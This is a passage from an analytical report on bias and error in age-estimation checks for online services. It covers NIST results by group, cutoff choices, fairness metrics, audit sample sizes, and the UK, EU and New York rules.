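| dermalog-002 | 16.7% → 3.7% | 3.4% → 0.9% | 12.5% → 21.0% |
| daon-000 | 6.7% → 2.4% | 9.4% → 2.7% | 12.1% → 18.5% |

With innovatrics-001, the gap between girls and boys shrinks from 1.9 percentage points to 0.3. The ratio falls only from about five to about four, although the rates at a threshold of 28 are so small that rounding makes the second ratio very uncertain. Out of 1,000 of each sex, the service would catch 20 more girls and four more boys.

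The burden of this change falls on young adults. Stopping an extra 7.6% of adults across a 54-year age range is equivalent to stopping everyone in four more years of that range. Many online services have younger users than the population used for NIST's average. If a service's adults were spread evenly between 18 and 34, and nearly all the adults the check stops were in that range, the change would raise the share stopped from about 38% to 63%.

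Whether raising the challenge age is worthwhile depends on how many users are minors. Suppose a tenth are, all aged 14 to 17 and half of them girls. For every 1,000 users, raising the challenge age would catch about 1.2 more minors and stop about 68 more adults, or about 57 adults for each additional minor caught. If three-tenths of users were minors, the ratio would be about 15 to one. An operator who raises the challenge age is implicitly judging that missing one minor is worse than stopping that many adults.

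Better software can achieve the same protection while stopping fewer adults. At a challenge age of 25, regula-000 misses the same share of boys and fewer girls than yoti-003 does at 28. It stops 12.6% of adults, compared with 15.2% for yoti-003. To miss no more than 1% of 17-year-olds, regula-000 and idemia-002 need a challenge age of 26, innovatrics-001 needs 27, yoti-003 needs 30 and daon-000 needs 33.

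Those ages apply to 17-year-olds as a whole, so they would not meet a limit on the miss rate in the worst group. At a challenge age of 25, innovatrics-001 misses 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average across the twelve groups by sex and region of birth, but 22% of West African girls. An operator that promised to miss no more than 5% in any group would need a challenge age above 25.

### How NIST weights the two kinds of error

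Hanaoka and colleagues combine the error rates for different ages into one score for minors, called ineffectiveness, and one for adults, called inconvenience:

ineffectiveness = Σ wᵢpᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ, over ages below the limit

inconvenience = Σ wᵢpᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ, over ages from the limit upwards

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, and mᵢ and fᵢ are the error rates at that age. For minors, pᵢ is the chance that a person of age i would try to get past the check, and for adults it is the chance that they would use the service.

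The assumed share of 17-year-olds who would try, 60%, has no effect on the ineffectiveness score by itself, because it cancels out of the fraction. The score depends on how steeply the share falls for younger children, to 1.1% at 13. With equal numbers at each age from 14 to 17, the 17-year-olds would account for 64% of the score and the 14-year-olds for 3%.

However, the published scores appear to use these weights in reverse. For innovatrics-001 at a challenge age of 25, the weights as described give an ineffectiveness of 3.8%, but the published figure is 1.1%. Giving 64% of the weight to 14-year-olds and 3% to 17-year-olds reproduces that figure and the published scores of several other algorithms. The printed formula for pᵢ has the same reversal. NIST's ineffectiveness table therefore very probably measures how well the software stops the youngest teenagers, not the oldest.

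Reversing the weights changes how the software compares. In the published table, unissey-001 and cvut-001 tie at 6.7%. With the weights as described, unissey-001 would score 16% and cvut-001 13%, because unissey-001 is worse with 17-year-olds and only slightly better with 14-year-olds. Neither set of weights is correct for every service. An operator that considers exposing a 14-year-old to adult content worse than exposing a 17-year-old has a reason to give younger children more weight, even if fewer of them try to get in.

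Weights can also differ by sex. Hanaoka and colleagues mention that an analyst might know that women are less likely than men to try to defeat a check, and could give them less weight. For innovatrics-001, counting girls half as much as boys would reduce the combined missed-minor rate for ages 14 to 17 from 1.45% to 1.13% without protecting any more children. Such weighting might suit a shop selling alcohol, but not a chatbot that checks every user.

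The inconvenience score also depends on how much weight it gives to stopping people between the legal limit and the challenge age. Hanaoka and colleagues reject the argument that this should count for less because these people should expect a further check. They argue that a challenge age is necessary only because the technology is imperfect, which is a good reason to count a 20-year-old's inconvenience in full. But giving equal weight to every age up to 71 still makes the burden seem light on services that few older people use. The researchers call their model of attempts "ad hoc" and expect local analysts to replace it.

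### Separate cutoffs for different groups

An operator could raise the challenge age only for the groups whose minors the software misses most often, rather than for everyone. With a challenge age of 28 for female users and 25 for male users, innovatrics-001 would miss 0.4% of girls and 0.5% of boys aged 14 to 17, and regula-000 would miss 0.3% of each.

The invented groups A to D show what adults could gain. As before, the software overestimates ages in group A by two years and underestimates them in group B by two years. Its estimates are unbiased for C and D but more scattered for D. If the operator wants to miss no more than 1% of 17-year-olds in any group, a common challenge age would have to be 28.6 because of group D.

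| Group | Challenge age that misses 1% of 17-year-olds | 30-year-olds stopped at that age | 30-year-olds stopped at 28.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.0 | 2% | 13% |
| B | 22.0 | 2% | 58% |
| C | 24.0 | 2% | 32% |
| D | 28.6 | 39% | 39% |

Separate cutoffs would spare most 30-year-olds in groups A, B and C a needless check while keeping every group within the ceiling. These three groups would also have equal error rates for both minors and adults. But separate cutoffs cannot help the adults in group D, because that group's age estimates are noisy, and no cutoff can separate minors from adults as well with noisy estimates as with precise ones.

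The practical objection is that the service has to know each user's group. If users declared it themselves, a teenager could choose the group with the lowest challenge age. If software inferred it from a photograph, its mistakes would bring back some of the inequality. A 17-year-old in group A who got group B's cutoff would have a 16% chance of passing. If the software confused the two groups 10% of the time, the missed-minor rate would rise from 1% to 2.5% in group A and fall slightly, to 0.9%, in group B.

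These mistakes could affect children who already have the least protection. In the experiment by Bahiru and colleagues, even the network trained on balanced photographs classified only 72% of Black women as women. If a service used such a network to apply a lower challenge age to males, it would wrongly apply that age to many Black girls. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) shows that unreliable inference of sex and ethnicity also makes fairness audits more biased and less precise. An audit can instead use a sample of people who have stated their own sex and ethnicity, but a live service would have to infer both for every user.

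Discrimination law is a further obstacle to separate cutoffs. Under the rule for innovatrics-001, a woman with an estimated age of 26 would have to show a document, but a man with the same estimate would not. Britain's Equality Act generally forbids businesses to treat customers less favourably because of their sex or race. Good statistics may not be enough of a defence. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different prices. Child protection is different from insurance, and an operator could argue that separate cutoffs give both sexes the same chance of an error. A common cutoff is easier to defend than a rule that names a sex or race, but it still carries some legal risk, because the Act restricts neutral rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage unless the business can justify them.

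The moral disagreement is similar. Supporters of separate cutoffs hold that fair treatment means an equal chance of being judged correctly, and that a common cutoff favors whichever group the software suits. Opponents hold that a person should not face a stricter test because the software misjudges others of the same sex or ancestry. The opponents' case is stronger when groups are broad. A challenge age for "West Africans" would apply to people from eight countries, many of whom the software may judge correctly.

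### Correcting the estimator

Subtracting a group's average error from its members' estimated ages has the same effect as giving the group a separate cutoff, so the same practical and legal objections apply, even if the subtraction may sound less objectionable. For example, taking two years off every estimate in group A and keeping the challenge age at 25 stops the same people as leaving the estimates alone and raising the challenge age to 27 for that group.

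Retraining the estimator requires group labels only for the training and test photographs, and everyone who then uses the software gets the same program and cutoff. Retraining can also reduce the scatter in age estimates. Neurotechnology's improvement for African boys between versions was much larger than most services could achieve by adjusting a cutoff. However, an operator that buys its software depends on the supplier to retrain it.

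If the software reported how uncertain each estimate was, an operator could also vary the cutoff, requiring a larger margin for a dark or blurred photograph than for a clear one. In the model, a margin of 2.3 standard deviations above 17 gives a challenge age of 24.0 for an unbiased estimate with a spread of three years and 28.6 for one with a spread of five. This would give group D the stricter cutoff it needs without identifying its members, and users could often lower their cutoff by taking a better photograph. It would not correct bias, and it would fail if the software understated the uncertainty for certain groups.

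### When fairness measures disagree

An operator has to measure whether a remedy has narrowed the gap, and the result can depend on the measure it uses. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) calls for testers of biometric systems to report both differences and ratios between groups' error rates, but does not prescribe a single fairness score.

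The standard is firmer about thresholds. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the standard recommends applying one threshold to every group in a test, and warns that choosing the best threshold for each group makes software look fairer than it is. This advice concerns measurement and does not prohibit services from using separate thresholds. But a supplier's test with a separate threshold for each group would reveal little about a service that applies Challenge-25 to everyone.

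NIST's own results show how much the measure matters. These figures are for 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, in the twelve groups by sex and region:

| Algorithm | Average rate | Worst group | Worst minus best | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 1.9% | 7% | 7 points | 0.55 |
| cyberlink-001 | 4.7% | 12% | 10 points | 0.34 |
| innovatrics-001 | 4.8% | 22% | 22 points | 0.71 |
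| daon-000 | 14.3% | 25% | 22 points | 0.30 |

The Gini coefficient ranks daon-000 as the fairest of the four, but the gap between the best and worst groups puts it in a tie for last with innovatrics-001. The averages for cyberlink-001 and innovatrics-001 are almost the same, but innovatrics-001 has nearly twice the worst-group rate. The worst-group rate is the most useful single figure for a service that aims to protect children, because it improves only if the service misses fewer children in the group it protects least.

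Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond base metric* that combining many subgroups into one figure is a modelling choice that researchers often overlook. Combining subgroups too early can hide opposite errors. Chouldechova points out in the 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that balancing error rates overall does not ensure balance at finer levels. For example, the algorithm hzailu-001 passes similar shares of girls (36%) and boys (34%) aged 14 to 17. But among 17-year-old East Europeans it passes 66% of girls and 44% of boys, and among South Asians 51% of girls and 68% of boys.

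Research on face recognition, which compares identities instead of estimating ages, has reached similar conclusions. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) finds that measuring bias by differences can rank the same classifiers differently than measuring it by ratios. The testing company Fime and its academic partners compared 19 fairness measures. According to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the measures can lead to different conclusions, and the right measure depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, concludes that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

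A similarly titled paper, Alsayed's *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), is much weaker evidence. It tested two face recognition models and reported high scores, between 0.99 and 1.14, on a new index of disagreement, where 0 means that the fairness measures agree perfectly. But it grouped people by the first letter of their names, so the results don't show how much the measures disagree when people are grouped by sex or ethnicity.

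The index may also be misleading. In Alsayed's example table, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy and on both error rates. If the index ranks groups from the highest number to the lowest on every measure, it counts high accuracy and low error as a disagreement. Calculated that way, the formula gives about 0.9 for the table, close to the reported scores. Converting accuracy into an error rate first gives about 0.02.

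## Designing and testing an age-conditioned safety policy

To choose a cutoff, an operator has to weigh the harm of restricting an adult against the harm of treating a minor as an adult. Error rates do not measure these harms, and the balance between them differs from one restriction to another.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, c_A the cost of restricting an adult and c_M the cost of leaving a minor unrestricted. The average cost of each choice is:

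restricting: (1 − p) × c_A

not restricting: p × c_M

Restricting is cheaper when p × c_M is greater than (1 − p) × c_A, which rearranges to:

p > c_A / (c_A + c_M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only this ratio matters, so the operator does not have to put a monetary value on either mistake. An operator that has never discussed the ratio still chooses one when it sets a cutoff. A cutoff of 50%, for example, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

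The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the software understates them by half for one group. A user in that group with a true 18% chance of being a minor gets a score of 9% and stays unprotected. The expected loss from that decision is 1.62 c_A (18% of 9 c_A), about twice the 0.82 c_A expected from restricting the user.

The service protects members of this group only when their true probability of being a minor is above 20%. An operator would choose that cutoff on purpose only if it thought missing a minor was four times as bad as restricting an adult, rather than nine times. The scoring error therefore has the same effect as giving the safety of this group's children less than half the intended weight. If the scores were calibrated in every group, the same cutoff would minimise the average harm from errors in each, though error rates could still differ between groups.

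The harm from missing a minor, c_M, also has to be net of the harm that restriction would do to that minor. Lueks and colleagues point out that restricting access can infringe children's rights to information, education and free expression. A 16-year-old who asks about emergency contraception, or how to report a violent parent, may be harmed more by a restricted answer than by a full one. If subtracting the harm of restriction reduces c_M from nine to four, the cutoff doubles to 20%. If it reduces c_M to zero, the restriction isn't justified even for a user who is certainly 16.

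Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and parents, teenagers and companies will disagree about them. If an operator publishes the ratio it uses, they can at least dispute a specific number.

### Separate cutoffs for separate restrictions

Restrictions differ greatly in what they cost an adult. Showing a helpline number costs almost nothing, while closing an account can cost someone years of saved work. These invented costs are all on the same scale:

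| Restriction | c_A | c_M | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show helpline numbers when self-harm comes up | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Withhold detailed fasting instructions | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Turn off romantic role play | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Close the account | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| All four as one switch | 18.1 | 29.9 | 38% |

If a single cutoff controls all four restrictions, a user with a 20% chance of being a minor gets no protection, not even the helpline numbers. With a separate cutoff for each restriction, the service shows this user the helpline numbers and withholds the fasting instructions, but does not restrict role play or the account. The average loss for this user falls from 6.0 to 3.1, assuming the losses from the four restrictions can be added together.

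Separate cutoffs also limit the damage from a biased score. If the software halves the score of a user with a true 18% chance, the user loses the protection on fasting but keeps the helpline numbers.

Some lawmakers already restrict particular features. New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act require covered platforms to get parental consent before giving minors personalised feeds or late-night notifications (ZwillGen, *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, 2026). The British government plans to bar under-16s from certain social media, but on a wider range of services it would restrict only high-risk features such as livestreaming and contact with strangers, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

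The drawback of using a separate cutoff for each restriction is that it makes the policy more complex. Each cutoff has its own rates of missed minors and misflagged adults in every group, so four restrictions need four sets of results. Users may also struggle to understand why they have lost one feature but not another. A service could reduce both problems by using two or three levels of restriction.

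### Protections for everyone

Some protections can be applied without estimating each user's age. Without an estimate, every user's probability of being a minor is the share of minors on the service. If that share is 10%, the values in the table justify showing helpline numbers to everyone but not turning off role play for everyone. A protection that applies to everyone misses no minors in any group, so it cannot be unequal in the way an age-based protection can.

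*NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), from the US privacy organisation EPIC, proposed that platforms in New York turn off addictive feeds and night-time notifications for all users, and check a user's age only if the user asks to turn them on. Suppose the check mistakes 5% of adults in one group and 10% in another for minors, and each group has 100,000 adults. If everyone has to take the check, it misclassifies 5,000 adults in the first group and 10,000 in the second. If only 30% of each group asks for the features, it misclassifies 1,500 and 3,000. The second group's error rate is still twice the first's, but far fewer adults are affected. The groups can also still differ in how often the check mistakes minors for adults, though only among minors who ask for the features.

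British and Californian rules leave room for such a design. Lueks and colleagues describe the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code as giving services a choice between treating all users as children and reliably telling children from adults. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar choice in California's 2022 design code law.

The main objection is that adults lose information. An adult can go a day without a personalised feed, but a nurse who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous may need the answer at once. Someone caring for a sister with an eating disorder may need details that a service would withhold from a 14-year-old. If everyone gets the teenager's answer, some of these adults will turn to worse sources. Adults who refuse to take a selfie or have no identity document would also stay restricted permanently.

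Restrictions can keep useful information from teenagers too. Under the ISO/IEC standard on age assurance, operators are to describe how they avoid unduly restricting children's or adults' access to news, health and education services. Applying a protection to all users is therefore easiest to justify when it adds help or removes a feature people can do without, and hardest when it restricts factual answers.

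### Defaults when the age is uncertain

When a service knows little about a user, its estimate of the probability that the user is a minor should be close to the share of minors among similar users. Whether it should then apply a restriction depends on the restriction. If the share is 10%, the service should show helpline numbers but leave the account open. OpenAI's promise to use the teen version of ChatGPT when in doubt applies one default to several restrictions, and that default may not be justified for some of them.

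New York chose the opposite default. Tech Policy Press' *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* explains that a platform may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor. This spares adults whom the software cannot classify, but it can create a large gap in protection between groups of children.

Suppose a platform offers only a face check and treats users as adults when the result is inconclusive. When the check does reach a result for a 17-year-old, it wrongly passes them 10% of the time. If it is inconclusive for 5% of 17-year-olds in one group and 30% in another, the platform will treat 14.5% of 17-year-olds in the first group as adults and 37% in the second.

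A service can reduce the inequality by making the check work for more people, for example by helping users take better-lit photographs. A protective default would only shift the burden to the second group's adults.

ISO/IEC distinguishes a technical failure from an ordinary wrong result, and requires a system to deny access by default when it fails. A shop would therefore refuse the sale. A chatbot could instead switch temporarily to its teen rules, which would harm an adult much less than closing the account.

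### Asking the user

ISO/IEC considers a stated age alone ineffective for granting access to restricted content, but notes that it can help a service provide age-appropriate information. These positions are consistent because people have a motive to claim to be adults but little to claim to be children.

Suppose that a user has a 20% chance of being a minor, and that 70% of minors and 99% of adults would say they are adults. If the user says "I'm under 18", the chance rises to 88%. If the user says "I'm an adult", it falls only to 15%. A chatbot that asks before giving fasting advice should therefore believe the first answer but give the second little weight. If it restricts anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor, it would still restrict the user who claims to be an adult.

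Asking users their age avoids relying on how they look or write. But it would become less useful as teenagers learned which answer unlocks the content, and it would restrict only the children who kept telling the truth. Asking about age during a conversation about suicide could also make a frightened user leave. Offering help first is better in that situation, since the offer is suitable at any age.

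### Proofs that reveal only an age band

An operator can avoid guessing a user's age if the user presents digital proof that they are over 18, or between 13 and 17. A trusted organisation checks the user's age once and issues the proof, and the service checks that the proof is genuine. ISO/IEC advises providers not to disclose the person's birth date or appearance, and to disclose an exact age only when the service specifically requires it. According to A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025), the European Commission has released a prototype app that gives platforms proof of age without disclosing personal data to them.

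Such proofs remove the bias in age estimates, but unequal access to documents can introduce another. For Britain's planned limit of 16, Ofcom lists four suitable methods: facial age estimation, bank checks, digital identity and photo ID. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* reports that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get online. About 150,000 people of that age have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

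ISO/IEC recognises that people without standard documents can need an alternative, but a face estimate would bring the bias back for them.

NetChoice, a technology industry association, raises the broader privacy objection that screening out minors requires every user to hand over information first. Stalla-Bourdillon's *The Commission’s approach to age assurance* argues that the European Commission overstates how proportionate age verification and estimation are and sidelines data protection. An age-band proof addresses part of this criticism because it reveals very little to the service. However, the issuer may still learn more, and a badly designed proof could let several services recognise the same person. A parent or older sibling could also lend a proof to a child.

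### What an audit has to measure

Few operators can currently say whether their checks work equally well for different groups. Ofcom's report to Parliament analysed 32 services that completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025. Only two reported accuracy by demographic attributes such as gender, skin tone or age band. Several relied on their suppliers' demographic tests without showing Ofcom the underlying data. Ofcom was concerned about the number of services with no evidence of fairness from their own users.

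An adequate audit begins with people whose true ages come from a reliable source outside the service, such as a birth record. Each participant must consent, and a parent must consent for younger children. The auditor should recruit people by age and demographic group, not from users the software has flagged as minors, because that sample would leave out every minor the software missed.

The audit should report results for each year of age, broken down by combinations of sex, ethnicity, skin tone and dialect. Four years of age, two sexes, six ethnic groups, three ranges of skin tone and two dialects give 288 combinations. No realistic audit could test all of them well, so the auditor should name the most important ones in advance, such as 17-year-old West African girls for a face check. A statistical model can pool information about the rest, but its estimates for rare combinations will depend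 heavily on its assumptions. For dialect, comparing messages with the same content in different dialects would show how much of the error comes from wording.

For each group, the audit should report how often the software misses minors and how often it flags adults as minors. If the software estimates age in years, the audit should also report the average signed error. It should give a margin of error for each figure, calculated by resampling people rather than individual attempts, as Stewart and colleagues did with children's voices, because repeated attempts by one child add little information about other children.

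Counting the children who pass at least once also shows the effect of retries. Stewart and colleagues tried a rule under which a child passed as over 13 only if a model both answered "yes" when asked whether the child was over 13 and estimated an age of at least 13. The rule brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and study. With Nemotron, however, 23.6% of the children in one study passed at least once.

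The audit also has to cover the service as people use it. Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole path from the user's input to the answer, and recording software versions, model identifiers and dates. They also recommend stating how refusals are counted in every error rate. Tech Policy Press makes a related point about services that send users through several checks.

An auditor could give consenting participants new accounts and follow them for several months, recording each age guess, further check and appeal, and how long each account spent under the wrong rules. Participants should use their own phones and write as they normally do. Some of the minors should try to pass as adults, while a researcher makes sure that those who succeed are not exposed to harmful material. ISO/IEC requires operators to determine accuracy for each configuration of a system and review it regularly,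 so a new model or cutoff should lead to a new test.

### How many children an audit needs

Suppose a service misses 1% of minors in one group and 3% in another. The number needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.03, which gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 minors from each group. Even with that many, the comparison would depend on about eight missed minors in one group and 23 in the other.

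Testing 17-year-olds in twelve groups by sex and region would take about 9,200 people, and testing every age from 14 to 17 would take about 36,700. An industry participant told the UK's science department that collecting photographs costs £50 a person. At that rate, the larger audit would cost about £1.8 million, which a large company can afford but many small services can't.

Testing each group against a maximum miss rate takes fewer children. Suppose an operator has to show that it misses less than 3% of minors in a group. The auditor tests 305 minors and passes the service if it misses no more than four. A service whose true miss rate is 3% would have only a 5% chance of passing, while one whose rate is 1% would have an 81% chance.

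This test is too strict when every group has to pass. If the true miss rate is 1% in all twelve groups, the chance that all of them pass is only 8%. Testing 650 minors from each group and allowing up to 12 misses raises that chance to about 82%. A group with a true miss rate of 3% would still have only about a 5% chance of passing. The total for 17-year-olds is then 7,800, somewhat fewer than comparing groups two at a time would require.

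### Collecting children's demographic data

The information that makes an audit useful is also sensitive. A file that links a child's face, messages, age and ethnicity would be valuable to an identity thief or an advertiser. European data protection law treats ethnicity as special category data, and processing it requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis.

An operator cannot simply reuse the selfies from its age checks for an audit. ISO/IEC tells providers to delete personal data once they have established a result, and not to use it for another purpose without explicit consent. The audit therefore needs separate volunteers, who may differ from other users. Families that distrust technology companies may refuse to take part, and if refusal is more common in some groups, the audit may include only those groups' most trusting members.

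An audit poses a greater risk of identifying someone than a single age check does. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested whether the internal data of face-based models could be used to tell if two photographs showed the same person. The age estimators fell far short of the accuracy that identity checks require. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, a company that sells such an estimator, but used public benchmarks. If the result is right, an estimator that discards the photograph poses little risk of identifying anyone. An audit, however, has to keep photographs or messages that can identify a child long enough to test the software.

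An independent tester can reduce the risk by keeping the data and running the operator's software on it, as NIST does with face algorithms. The operator would receive error rates for each group but no individual records. The tester could store an age in years and months instead of a birth date, withhold results for very small groups, and delete the material after an agreed period. For text, volunteers could answer set questions so nobody has to hand over private conversations. Account behaviour is harder to test because an outside tester would have to follow real or specially created accounts.

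An audit carries a privacy risk for its volunteers, but without one, children bear a risk they never agreed to. If a service has a million 17-year-olds from each of two groups and misses 1% of one group and 3% of the other, it misses 20,000 more minors in the second group. That seems a good reason to test 765 volunteers from each group, provided they can withdraw and the tester protects their data.

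### What the rules require on bias

Official texts mostly state a principle on bias and leave out a number:

| Text | Limit on missed minors | Limit on differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025 | None | None, but error rates should be "similar" |
| Ofcom's guidance | None | None, but no "significant bias" |
| European Commission's guidelines | None | None, but methods must suit all minors |
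| New York's SAFE for Kids rules | 0.1% to 15%, depending on age | None in the published summaries |

ISO/IEC requires a low spread of errors that is consistent across demographic groups, which it calls outcome error parity. It applies this requirement to both missed minors and misflagged adults, and recommends reporting both rates. But it leaves the choice of methods and age limits to policy makers and does not define how close "similar" rates have to be. An operator could therefore meet the standard's wording even if its error rates differed between groups by more than a parent would accept.

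Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) has four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Providers should make sure AI-based methods have been trained and tested on data reflecting the diversity of their users, and should monitor results by characteristics such as race and sex. Ofcom describes error parity as equal "numbers" of errors in different groups, but an audit should compare error rates because groups differ in size.

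Ofcom also mentions outcome parity, meaning equal numbers of positive or negative results across groups, but this is a poor target for age checks because some groups have more teenagers than others. Ofcom covers access to documents under a separate principle of accessibility rather than its fairness criterion, so an operator has to consider both to find out which users can't get past the check.

Ofcom deliberately chose principles over a metrics-based threshold and accepts some trade-off between the criteria, according to Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026), a law firm's guide to Ofcom's parallel rules for pornography providers. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) extends the work to the planned social media age limit, and VPNLab reports that it uses the same four criteria. A flexible rule can adapt as technology improves, but a regulator will find it harder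 to prove that an operator has broken it.

The European Commission's guidelines include non-discrimination among five criteria. In the summary by Lueks and colleagues, an age-assurance method must be accessible and appropriate for all minors, whatever their disability, language, ethnic origin, gender, religion or minority status. The mention of language might cover errors with dialect, though the summary does not mention dialect specifically. The Commission calls the guidelines a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging compliance, though they are not rigid rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Europe's Digital Services Act Says About Age Assurance*.

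Australia's ban requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s off social media. That phrase sets no limit on errors, overall or for any particular group. VPNLab reports that the British government presents its own "highly effective" test as tougher.

New York is the main exception on overall accuracy. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the highest share of minors whom a method may wrongly pass:

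| Age | Limit |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

The rules take effect on 25 January 2027. They also require methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around them. Tech Policy Press criticises this figure because it depends on which tricks the tester tries.

Separate limits for each age prevent good results for young children from hiding bad results for 17-year-olds, but good results for one sex or ethnic group can still hide bad results for another. If a group makes up a tenth of 17-year-olds and a method misses 5% of the rest, it could miss everyone in that group and still have an overall rate of 14.5%. NIST's August 2025 results at Challenge-25 include a milder case. On average across twelve groups, daon-000 missed 14.3% of 17-year-olds, just within New York's limit, but it missed 25% of West African girls. The NYC Health Department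 (2025) praised the tiers in the draft rules but warned that this error rate could vary widely by sex, ethnicity, age and image quality.

The limits also don't count refusals or inconclusive results. The face check in the earlier example would meet the 15% limit in both groups, even though the platform treated 37% of 17-year-olds in one of them as adults. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that annual certification also measures the rate of inconclusive results and applies a separate "total accuracy minimum", which may catch some of these cases.

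Certifiers must also measure how often adults are misflagged, but Tech Policy Press notes that the rules set no limit on this error rate, which gives platforms a reason to prefer methods that wrongly restrict adults. It also criticises the lack of a standard for the whole system and of a requirement to publish test results. NetChoice, by contrast, objects that annual testing will burden small services most.

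According to Marshalkin, NIST's digital identity guidelines for US federal systems say that when software checks whether two faces belong to the same person, no demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The limit does not cover age estimation. If it did, daon-000 would fail because its rate for West African girls is 75% above its average, and innovatrics-001 would fail by much more, with 22% against an average of 4.8%.

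A relative limit of this kind is also very hard to test when errors are rare. Distinguishing a 1.25% error rate from a 1% rate would take about 28,000 minors from each group, while testing a group against a 3% ceiling would take 650.
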